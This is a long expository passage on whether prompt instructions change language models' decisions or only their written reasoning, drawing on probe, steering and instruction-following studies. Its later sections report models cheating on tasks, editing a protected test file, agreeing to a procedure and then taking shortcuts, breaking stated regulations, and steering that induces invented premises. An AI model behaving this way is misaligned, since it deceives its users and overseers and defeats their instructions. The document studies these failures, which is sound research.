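A difference-of-means probe is linear, meaning it combines the activations in a single weighted sum. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer, one of four options, from its activations as it reasoned. The best linear probe they tried was right 32% of the time, compared with 88% for the nonlinear probe they used.

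Token position probably explains much of the difference. Cox and colleagues always read the activations at the same token, after the model has read the question and just before it responds. A linear probe for the whole chain of thought applies the same weights at every token, and most tokens in a long text have more to do with the next word than with the final answer.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and read its activations just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate. In 97% of cases, one probe correctly identified the candidate the model was about to name. A second probe of the same design, trained to identify the final answer, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

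The answers being predicted also differ. "Impossible" means much the same in every question about anachronisms, so a single direction in the activations can represent it across questions. Boppana and colleagues had to predict the letters A to D, which stand for something different in each question.

### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test steering, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its activations along the probe direction *w*, towards the opposite answer, at every token it wrote. The controls were random vectors of the same length at right angles to *w*. Steering along *w* changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task. At high strengths the random vectors changed about half the answers, as expected if the disruption had reduced the model to guessing. The two larger models were less affected by random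 vectors, so the contrast is clearest for them.

The researchers then had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning that led to the changed answers, and two patterns stand out:

- *Confabulation*: the model invents a premise that supports the answer. Asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, and pushed towards "yes", a model wrote that Messi is a basketball player.
- *Non-entailment*: the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

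But the most common result was both faults together. In a sample of 200 responses, GPT-5-mini found both a false premise and an unsupported conclusion in 108, only a false premise (confabulation) in 47, and only an unsupported conclusion (non-entailment) in 40. When it classified them again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. Responses with both faults became more common as the push got stronger, which suggests general damage to the tested model's reasoning.

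Non-entailment suggests that the push changed the answer without going through the text. But the push was still active while the model wrote the answer, so it may only have made "no" more likely at that point. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future tests stop the push before the final phrase. Confabulation is better evidence that the push affected the reasoning, because the false premise comes before the answer.

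The method worked poorly on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. The AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even there steering changed hardly any more answers than the random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write. The technique could also be unsuited to GPT-OSS, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left the same model out of their steering tests because they thought this design needed a different method.

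### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of software tools, such as a weather service, and had to decide whether to call one. The requests came from the benchmarks When2Call and BFCL. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each position, so no single probe had to fit every token.

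Before the first reasoning token, the probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The AUROC dipped when the reasoning was about 5% complete and was close to 1 at the end. The probe's predictions before and at the end of the reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the reasoning changed the decision or the first prediction was wrong.

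Some of this early success may come from obvious cues in the prompt. In When2Call, for example, some requests come with no tools, so there is nothing to call. A classifier given only the prompt text would show how much the activations add.

To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the average activations before "no call" from the average before "call". They then added or subtracted this difference while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, from the weakest of three steering strengths to the strongest, with 100 cases for each direction.

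| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% to 49% | 16% to 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6% to 26% | 11% to 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% to 11% | 3% to 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9% to 58% | 29% to 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size that separates true from false statements in a logic task, and this changed no decisions. The result also suggests that few of the changes in the table would have happened on a rerun without steering.

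In one case, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B reasoned that it could not play music with this tool and told the user so. When pushed strongly towards calling a tool, it again noted that the tool only changed the volume, but then wrote "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and made the call.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how the steered reasoning differed from the original. They agreed on the classification of 161 cases in which steering had induced a tool call. In 156 of these, the reasoning invented facts or dismissed a limitation it had just acknowledged. The task partly explains this result, because when no available tool can satisfy a call, it is hard to argue for making it without doing one or the other. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning more often hedged or changed direction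 partway through.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned first. On When2Call, the strongest steering prevented 18% of calls and induced 29% without reasoning, compared with 49% and 62% with reasoning. Reasoning should have made little difference if the model had already fixed its decision and was only commenting on it. The reasoning may have contributed to the decision, so that each distorted sentence influenced the next. Steering may also have had more effect because a longer response gave it more tokens to act on. On either explanation, the decision could still be changed after the reasoning began.

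Steering can also change which tool a model picks. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, a 2026 study of eight models, steering switched the model from one named tool to another in 56–78% of test pairs. But at the last layer, directly raising the score of the desired tool's name worked at least as well, so steering late in the network may do little more than favour certain words. At middle layers, steering switched more pairs than this simpler method in three of the models, so it seems to have some further effect there.

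### The same action with different reasoning

Even the strongest steering left many decisions unchanged, but it often changed the reasoning. This is the kettle pattern again, but caused by a change to the activations instead of a new sentence in the prompt. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens before and after steering for cases where the action stayed the same.

| Model and benchmark | Push against a call | Push towards a call |
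|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 208 → 477 | 158 → 156 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 266 → 474 | 307 → 305 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 678 → 645 | 261 → 365 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 259 → 565 | 709 → 819 |

In three of the four combinations, a push against calling a tool roughly doubled the length of the reasoning, and the model called the tool anyway. A push towards calling one had much less effect on length.

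The two judges agreed on 353 pairs in which the action did not change. In 239 of these (68%), they found no meaningful difference in the reasoning. In another 104 (29%), the steered model hedged or re-examined its choice much more without adding new information. The remaining ten fell into other categories.

In one example, a user asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, and Qwen3-4B called the weather tool after a short chain of thought. When the model was pushed against calling the tool, its chain of thought was 3.57 times as long. It covered whether the tool accepted states or only cities, and whether to ask the user to choose a city such as Cancun. The model then made exactly the same call.

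In another case, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. The steered model expressed much the same doubt about whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, but this time it asked for more information instead of making the call. The probe had given a tool call a probability of more than 99.9% in both cases. A reader could not have predicted which decision would change from either the probe's output or the kind of doubt in the text.

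The decisions that held may have been the clearer ones, where a user would want the model to hold firm. For both models, both benchmarks and both directions, the original reasoning was shorter on average in the cases that held than in the cases that changed. Qwen3-4B, for example, had averaged 208 tokens on the When2Call calls that did not change under the push and 537 on those that did.

The push was active at every token, so it may have produced the extra hedging directly. We therefore can't conclude from the hedging that the model was resisting the push or making a show of deliberation. Comparing the length of the reasoning under this push with its length under the unrelated direction would show whether any strong disturbance has the same effect.

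### Predicting whether the answer will be right

Some probes predict whether the model's answer will be correct rather than what it will be. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained one on Qwen3-8B's attempts at maths problems. It reached an AUC of 0.84 after the model had generated only four reasoning tokens. David concludes that the model assesses its own chances of success almost immediately.

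The probe might instead detect that a problem is hard. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two possibilities by asking where the pairs in an AUC come from. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, either to the same problem or to two different ones. If *λ* is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

AUC<sub>pooled</sub> = *λ* AUC<sub>within</sub> + (1 − *λ*) AUC<sub>between</sub>

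A probe that detects only difficulty gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its AUC within problems is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUC can still be high, because the probe ranks easy problems above hard ones. David used one attempt per problem, which makes *λ* zero, so his result cannot distinguish self-assessment from difficulty.

Bulut rebuilt the experiment with a small DeepSeek model and a public dataset that has 256 attempts at each problem. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUC was 0.849, very close to David's. Within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect attempts, the same probe scored 0.496, which is chance. Bulut also predicted the success of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions using only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, and got an AUC of 0.873.

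This doesn't rule out a real signal about the individual attempt. When Bulut trained a probe to find differences between attempts at the same problem, it reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, with most of the signal in three problems. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that activations early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but could still separate a correct from an incorrect answer to the same question. An early warning that a problem is hard can also be useful, but it doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer.

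### From readable to committed

Difficulty alone cannot explain how a probe tells "yes" from "no", but answer probes have a similar limit when they read activations before the reasoning. Every run of the same prompt has essentially the same activations until the model picks its first word, so the probe must give every run the same score. If the refund model declines in 14 of 20 runs and approves in 6, the probe cannot tell which runs will end in approval. At most, it can detect how strongly the model leans towards one answer. Whether that leaning amounts to a commitment depends on how often the runs agree.

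Opposing arguments change some early answers more often than others. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with altered versions that implied the opposite answer. This changed 52–78% of the answers about anachronisms but only 10–38% of the social judgments. The probe had predicted the answers to both tasks almost perfectly, so its AUC did not measure how firmly the models held them. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning the models could still abandon them. R1 abandoned an early answer without any intervention in the Python question from *Reasoning Theater*.

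Jo looked for the same thing in the car-wash question, where the right answer is to drive. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on Qwen3-8B just before it stated its recommendation. In five of the six runs that ended in "drive", the oracle predicted that Qwen3-8B would recommend "walk". On unrelated texts, it predicted "walk" only 17% of the time.

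Jo suggests that walking was the model's default and that long reasoning sometimes overrode it late. If so, a reading taken just before the recommendation should already have reflected the change to "drive". But even when the reading included the recommendation, the oracle identified "drive" in only three of the six runs. Its answers also depended heavily on the question's wording. On runs that ended in "walk", it was right 11 times out of 16 when Jo asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?", but only twice when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give. The result is too uncertain to show that reasoning overturned an earlier decision.

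A model can also hold readable information that has no clear effect on its answer. In the addition problems of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, linear probes could tell whether a column would receive a carried 1. When the researcher tried to make the models continue as if the carry were different, one method produced the expected answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another, and a second method never produced it. Being able to read the carry did not guarantee being able to control the answer, though the interventions may have missed the right part of the network.

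The forced answers in the same paper also settled late. In at most 18.8% of the attempts, every forced answer from the halfway point of the reasoning onward was correct.

Tool use is another example. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. Both probes were often accurate, but in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt, their directions were nearly at right angles, so moving the activations along one would barely move them along the other.

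On arithmetic, the four models' tool calls did not match their need for a tool in 27–54% of cases. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of these mismatches to models recognising that they needed a tool but not calling it. Bulut's objection applies here too, because a problem that a model sometimes gets wrong is by definition harder for that model. The first probe may have detected difficulty that the model never used as a reason to call a tool.

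In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues found that changing a model's activations can change the next step of its reasoning without changing its answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, they replaced its activations at a middle layer with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Some effect is expected here, because activations from just before a word should be good at producing that word. But the model changed its final answer in only 0.5% of cases.

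In other settings, the final answer can be easier to read than the next option the model will mention. Han and colleagues found this in Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, using a probe that could weigh all the earlier text. This was true even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

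Some decisions are not readable early. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose between acting and abstaining. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe did no better than a prediction from the text alone, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. This fits a decision that forms late, although a probe at the end may also be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written.

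One way to connect probe readings with behaviour is to train the probe to detect commitment. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the commitment boundary they defined from the model's activations, and report that it worked reliably across several model families.

In the kettle case, the manager could combine a probe with reruns. Suppose the probe gives the same strong "decline" score with and without the sentence about loyalty. If all 20 runs of each prompt end in "decline", the sentence probably had no effect on a decision that was already firm. If 5 of the 20 runs with the sentence end in a refund, the model was still deciding as it reasoned.

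## What people report when they revise prompts

Most people who revise prompts have no access to a model's activations, so they change an instruction, read the new output and decide whether the change helped. Their reports are mostly anecdotes and case studies about one model and one task, and few include a rerun of the old prompt for comparison. Such reports can establish that a model sometimes discusses an instruction and gives the same answer anyway, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

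### An appeal decided by GPT-4o

The best documented example comes from law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction, using materials from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either sympathetic (he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation) or unsympathetic (he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal). The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o ruled 25 times on each version and gave a paragraph of reasons each time.

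The federal judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, although none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. GPT-4o showed no such leniency. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported it, and in about three-quarters of runs when the precedent opposed it. Posner and Saran then tried six revisions of the prompt to bring its rulings closer to the judges'.

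| New instruction | Decisions | Written opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction | 17 or 18 in every version | Said a minority might reverse |
| Take the defendant's sympathy into account | No effect of sympathy, and the effect of precedent disappeared | Often mentioned his good conduct and dismissed it |
| Predict the rulings of five fictional judges | Two uphold, two reverse, one undecided | Gave each judge different reasons |
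| Rule according to a named legal philosophy | Upheld every time | Less legalistic when told to be a "realist" |
| Assess the conviction as a legal scholar | Stronger effect of precedent, and an effect of sympathy | Did not mention sympathy |
| Decide as a subject in a social science experiment | Same pattern as the original prompt | Not described |

The sympathy instruction told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy, and a reminder at the end of the prompt repeated the request. In one opinion, GPT-4o called the defendant's efforts at reconciliation "notable" but held that they did not lessen the severity of his actions. Two rewordings, one of which asked about regret, made no significant difference.

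This looks like the kettle case, but the instruction did change some decisions. GPT-4o upheld the conviction more often than before, including when the precedent favored reversal. With so few reversals left, an effect of sympathy would have been hard to detect. Precedent no longer had a measurable effect on the rulings, but 89% of the opinions still cited it.

Whether sympathy should have mattered is also debatable. It has no legal bearing on guilt in this case, and an instruction to take something into account doesn't specify how much weight to give it. A judge who considered the defendant's remorse and set it aside would have followed the instruction. GPT-4o failed only to imitate the human judges, which is what Posner and Saran wanted it to do.

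The test of legal philosophies is a clearer example of a model changing its reasons but not its answer. Posner and Saran used the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent that supported upholding the conviction. A legal realist, as they use the term, departs from formal rules when morality or policy calls for it. When they told GPT-4o to take that approach, it wrote about "the realities of modern conflict" but still upheld the conviction.

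GPT-4o had also predicted that two of the fictional judges, a believer in natural law and a pragmatist, would reverse, but it upheld when told to adopt those philosophies itself. The prompt included the essay the judges come from, a well-known one by Lon Fuller about cave explorers charged with murder. All five predictions matched how the judges had voted on the explorers, so GPT-4o may have copied those votes without working out what each philosophy implied for the appeal.

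Whether the defendant was sympathetic affected GPT-4o's decisions only under the legal scholar prompt, and the opinions did not mention it. Posner and Saran say this made GPT-4o more like a human judge. But as they describe the result, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the human judges did.

Posner and Saran warn that small changes in wording can alter a model's output, so they can't be sure that the content of each instruction caused the differences. When they later repeated the original experiment with the same random seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed, although the overall pattern held. They tested the revised prompts only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The study is good evidence that this model could discuss sympathy without becoming more lenient, but weak evidence about the smaller differences between prompts.

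### Accounts from people at work

In an account published by O'Reilly, a software developer describes arguing for a month with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant. The developer had told it that every outstanding fix must go into the current release of an open-source tool, and that there was no deadline. It kept proposing to move some fixes to a later release that nobody had planned.

In one message, the assistant cited the developer's "no v1.5.7 deferrals" rule as the reason for recommending another round of fixes for the current release, but still labelled a group of items "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7". The rule had affected part of the plan without removing the option it prohibited. A second agent, with separate memory, listed deferral as one of three options while noting that the rule allowed only the other two. Both messages referred to the rule, so forgetting can't explain either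 case.

The developer had Cowork search about six weeks of chats for similar incidents. It found more than a dozen, including five in which it proposed a deferral while the rule was in the conversation. Nobody counted how often it had followed the rule, and the model that made the errors also compiled the list. Its explanations of its own behaviour, such as "self-imposed" pressure, are even weaker evidence. The developer treats them as guesses to be tested, since a model has no direct access to the causes of its output.

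A later rule seemed to work better. It required the assistant to finish a response when the work was done, without proposing or queuing a next step. The old pattern did not return over hundreds of turns of varied work, but the developer calls this a small field test and admits having learned to avoid the pattern. The account documents individual incidents well, but it can't show how common they are or what caused them.

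A post on OpenAI's forum, *Assistant ignores latest instructions and overrides user constraints in edits*, is the weakest evidence here. The user complains that the assistant repeats mistakes after clear corrections, but gives no transcript, prompt, model name or count of the mistakes, so a reader can't tell whether the assistant ignored the corrections, misunderstood them or received conflicting ones.

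A course participant, whose account appears on the blog of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, counted how often OpenAI's o3 cheated under different prompts. The participant was trying to reproduce a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that o3 often cheats when asked to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the trained model almost the same. o3 cheated in all ten runs, for example by planning to skip the training. Adding a sentence that told it to train its own model and not copy the reference made essentially no difference. A different sentence threatening disqualification for cheating cut the number to three in ten.

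A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.003), so this is moderate evidence that the threat worked on this task. But it was only one task, and another model decided which runs counted as cheating. OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning, so we can't tell whether the ineffective sentence appeared there.

### Instructions that work only in part

Larger tests confirm that an instruction can reduce a behaviour without ending it. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles and checked whether they looked up solutions online or searched the test system for the answer. Models tried to cheat in 33.0% of attempts when no instruction prohibited it. The rate fell to 18.6% when they were told to solve the puzzles legitimately, and to 8.5% when they were given a list of prohibited actions and threatened with automatic failure.

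The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 65% to zero under the strictest prompt, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17% throughout. Kouremetis and colleagues ran each combination only once and estimate that differences of up to four puzzles for a single model could be chance, but the change for Opus is far larger.

Models that cheated rarely mentioned the prohibition first. The reported counts were 1 in about 90 cheating attempts under the milder instruction and 7 in 43 under the stricter one. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found the reverse in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* Twelve models recommended a supplier for an office purchase, with an environmental regulation in the prompt. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Of 6,743 recommendations that went against the regulation, 96% came with reasoning that mentioned it.

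The tasks may explain much of this contrast. A purchasing assistant has to justify its choice to an employee, whereas a hacking agent can run a search without explaining it. The 96% is also a share of violations, so it doesn't measure how often a model that mentions the regulation goes on to break it. Some of the violations were arguably permitted, because one version of the prompt described using certified suppliers as "not mandatory" and another stated only that a regulation existed.

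Okamoto and colleagues also tested a stronger instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asks. It raised compliance by an average of 7 percentage points for GLM 4.7 Flash and 76 for Grok 4.1 Fast across nine kinds of pressure from employees. Urgent deadlines were the hardest case. In one set-up with an urgent request and a small fine, Qwen 3.5 complied every time with the stronger instruction, but DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma 4 never did.

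The effect of an instruction also depends on what it asks for. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested coding agents on open-source projects that had rules about AI. When they quoted a rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate rose from 37% to 77%. When they quoted a ban on AI contributions, Sonnet refused in none of 30 runs and GPT-5.5 refused in only three. Obeying the ban would have meant refusing the user's request, whereas disclosure only required adding a sentence to the contribution.

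A model's agreement to follow an instruction can be as misleading as a mention in its reasoning. In Shin (2026), *The Compliance Gap*, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times to open files one at a time, then used a shortcut every time. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from 0% to 75%, which shows that the procedure was feasible.

A model's reasoning can look unbiased when its decisions are not, even if the prompt prohibits discrimination. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen job applicants and told them in every prompt not to discriminate. In simple tests, the applicant's race and gender made almost no difference. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in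 favour of Black and female applicants. They checked 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Because every prompt prohibited discrimination, the study did not measure how much bias the instruction removed.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) provides a controlled example of better reasoning without better answers. Nine models planned experiments to work out which of several mechanisms explained a system's behaviour. When the prompt asked them to reason in four explicit steps, the predictions in their reasoning scored higher for all nine. How often they identified the right mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. These results don't rule out a small improvement.

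A model can also perform an added check in every response without changing its recommendation. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), a document about one brand contained injected text, and two Claude models rarely recommended the brand. When the prompt required a verdict on whether each document had been tampered with, the models detected the injected text in every trial but still recommended the brand in only 4% and 0% of trials. They may have failed to discount the injected text, but a cautious adviser might also avoid a brand whose document had been tampered with.

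### Edits that succeed

People have little reason to write about an instruction that worked. They remember the corrections they had to repeat, and researchers look for conditions in which models fail. A collection of published cases will therefore make prompt edits seem less effective than they are.

Even studies of failure report many cases where the prompt worked. When Okamoto and colleagues stated the purchasing rule as a plain requirement, with no fine and no pressure from an employee, ten of the twelve models followed it every time. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether models that control robots abstain when they should, two models abstained in 18.2% and 15.4% of cases by default. A policy that presented abstaining as a valid choice raised these rates to 90.8% and 88.3%.

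Some apparent disobedience comes from conflicting instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding agents that had to follow a specification and pass tests that contradicted it. DeepSeek V4 Pro cited the order not to modify the test file, reasoned that it "might be a standard instruction" for normal cases, and edited the file. When the prompt made clear which goal came first, there was no cheating in 100 episodes at each level of pressure. Clear instructions do not always prevent cheating, however, and o3 cheated even when told to train its own model.

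### Checking whether an edit worked

The shop's manager can do better than compare two transcripts, with nothing more than the ability to run prompts:

1. Collect a set of past refund requests. Include some that the new instruction ought to decide, and write down the expected answers before running anything.
2. Run the old prompt twice on every request to measure the repeat baseline.
3. Run the new prompt once on every request, and count how many answers differ from the first run of the old prompt.
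4. Compare the two flip rates, and check whether the changes go in the direction the instruction intended.

Suppose the manager uses 200 ordinary requests. Twelve answers change when the old prompt is rerun (6%), and 18 change after the edit (9%). The difference is 3 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) ≈ 0.026,

or about 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 8 points, so the edit may have had no effect at all. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the manager would need about 1,200 requests.

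The more a model's answers vary between reruns, the more of them a revised prompt has to change for its effect to be detectable. In *Judge AI*, 24 of 100 decisions changed on a rerun, so by this method a revised prompt would have had to change about 37 to stand out clearly.

The formula assumes the two counts are independent, but both use the first run of the old prompt, and a request with a borderline answer may flip in both comparisons. If eight requests flipped in both, ten flipped only after the edit and four only on the rerun. The standard error then falls to √(14 − 6²/200) / 200, or about 1.9 points, and the difference could still be due to chance.

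The direction of the changes can reveal an effect that their total number does not, since random changes should go both ways about equally often. If 16 of the 18 changes after the edit were from "decline" to "approve", the instruction probably helped customers, even though the number of changes was close to the baseline. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length would then show whether any edit has this effect.

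To interpret a null result, the manager needs to test requests that the instruction ought to decide. The manager could write pairs of requests that the policy leaves to the shop's discretion, identical except that one customer has bought from the shop for nine years and the other is new. Suppose the model treats both customers alike under the old prompt. If it approves the long-standing customer much more often under the new prompt, the instruction works, and it changes few ordinary decisions because the 30-day rule already settles them. If the reasoning mentions loyalty in nearly every case but both customers still get refunds equally often, the instruction has changed what the model writes without changing its decisions.

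## Why an instruction can reach the reasoning but not the answer

Suppose the manager's tests show that the reasoning now mentions loyalty in nearly every case, while refunds are as rare as before. Several explanations fit that result, and more than one can be true of the same decision. The instruction may have had an effect too small to notice, or the model may have settled on its answer before it began to reason. A prior belief, or a habit learned from similar problems, may have outweighed the instruction. Training may have taught the model to mention instructions whether or not it follows them. Or "decline" may already have been the right answer.

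### An effect too small to see

A push that would reverse a close decision barely changes a probability that is already near 0 or 1. This is easiest to see in log-odds. If *p* is the probability of "decline", its log-odds are

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

so 0 means an even chance, and a positive number means that "decline" is more likely than not. Suppose the manager's sentence lowers *L* by 1.5 in every request.

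| Request | Log-odds of "decline" | Probability of "decline" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 4.0 → 2.5 | 98% → 92% |
| Close case | 0.5 → −1.0 | 62% → 27% |

The instruction has the same weight in both rows. But in the clear case, more than 90% of runs after the edit still end in "decline", and the manager would need about 200 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the close case, about 27 runs of each would be enough. In general, a small shift *s* in log-odds changes the probability *p* by roughly *s* × *p*(1 − *p*), so the same shift changes the probability about 13 times as much at 50% as at 98%.

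If this explanation is right, answers should change more often when the decision is close, and they do. In a separate run, Yorke measured how strongly GPT-4.1 preferred one answer to another, on a scale from 0 (a tie) to 2 (the strongest preference). When new criteria prioritised accuracy, the average preference was 0.69 on prompts where the outcome changed and 1.05 on prompts where it did not. In SAFE, the framing edit changed about half to four-fifths of the selected decisions but left 74–97% of matched scenarios unchanged across the whole benchmark. Tafveez attributes this difference to how close the selected cases were.

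Changed answers clustering among close calls is alone only weak evidence that an instruction had any effect, because close calls also change on reruns. When rerun with identical instructions, Yorke's judge changed its outcome on 43% of the prompts that had been exact ties and about 5% of those with the strongest preferences.

A probability that moves while the answer stays the same would be better evidence. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found this in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* by removing accents and apostrophes from French questions, or adding typing errors, at a low and a high intensity. At the low intensity, Qwen3-32B's accuracy hardly moved (80.7% to 80.5%), but its probabilities became significantly worse by two standard measures. The correct answers that became wrong were mostly ones the model had held by a small margin. This is the pattern that a small effect should produce,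 although these edits were not instructions.

### An answer fixed before the reasoning

If a model has already settled on an answer, it can discuss loyalty at any length without changing that answer. Probes can often predict the final answer from a model's activations before the reasoning starts, so this does seem to happen, at least on easy questions. But by then the model has also processed the manager's sentence. An early answer therefore explains why the discussion of loyalty made no difference, but not why the sentence itself had so little effect on the answer.

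If the early answer conflicts with the instruction, the reasoning has to work around the instruction, and we would expect strained arguments, such as invented facts or an objection that the model raises and then drops. The kettle reasoning contains no such arguments, but a model can also defend an early answer honestly if that answer is right.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning by deleting one sentence at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For GPT-5.4, a deletion changed 0.1% of answers about whether a review was positive or negative, and 8.8% of answers to school maths problems. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 14.8% and 4.8%. Answers depended more on the reasoning when a review contained conflicting cues, such as praise for the story and criticism of the acting. Deletions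 then changed 28–35% of answers from three models, including Claude Opus, compared with 3–18% when the review contained a single cue.

A low figure can also mean that the sentences duplicate one another. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the maths problems without reasoning and 96% with it, so it can't have chosen most of those answers before reasoning. Yet deleting a sentence changed only 1.4% of them. The highest figures are also doubtful. For o4-mini, deletions changed 88% of the answers about reviews, although there were only two possible answers and a blind guess would have matched the original about half the time. Missing or unreadable answers may account for some of those changes.

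In an experiment close to the shop's problem, they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but its answer didn't depend on them much more. Deleting a step changed the answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary prompt.

### A belief that bends the reasoning

People who already hold a view tend to look for evidence that supports it and discount the rest, a tendency that psychologists call confirmation bias. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the same pattern in three small models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They first took the probabilities *P<sub>i</sub>* that a model gave to the *n* options of a multiple-choice question without any reasoning, and treated these as its belief. To measure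 how strong the belief was, they used entropy, scaled to run from 0 (certain) to 1 (no preference):

*H* = −(1 / ln *n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *P<sub>i</sub>* ln *P<sub>i</sub>*

Before the edit, the clear refund case in the table above has an entropy of 0.13 and the close one 0.96.

The model then wrote its reasoning, and four stronger models voted on which option the reasoning supported. When a belief survives, the vote shows whether the model's reasoning favoured that belief or favoured another option that the model then didn't choose.

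The detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on questions of everyday knowledge. When its belief was strong, the model wrote less, devoted more of the text to explaining the option it reached, and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. The reasoning also supported its original choice more often. Reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on these questions from 71% to 69%. On algebra problems, where beliefs should matter less, it raised accuracy from 22% to 34%.

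In a further experiment, Wan and colleagues had one model answer questions using reasoning that another model had written. They kept only questions where the reasoning was enough to determine an answer and supported a different option from the one the answering model had preferred. Answering models with strong beliefs chose the supported option in 38–51% of cases, and those with weak beliefs did so in 57–83%.

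This result fits confirmation bias, but the log-odds example predicts the same result for an unbiased model. If the borrowed reasoning shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question, it will overturn a belief at 0.5 and leave one at 4.0 in place. The one-sided reasoning is better evidence that the belief shaped the text. But it could also arise because strong beliefs are common on easy questions, which need only a short argument with few words on the alternatives. Wan and colleagues also gave the models the facts that some questions depended on, so that the models had less room to recall selectively. Reasoning then helped Mistral and Llama about twice as much as before, but it helped OLMo slightly less.

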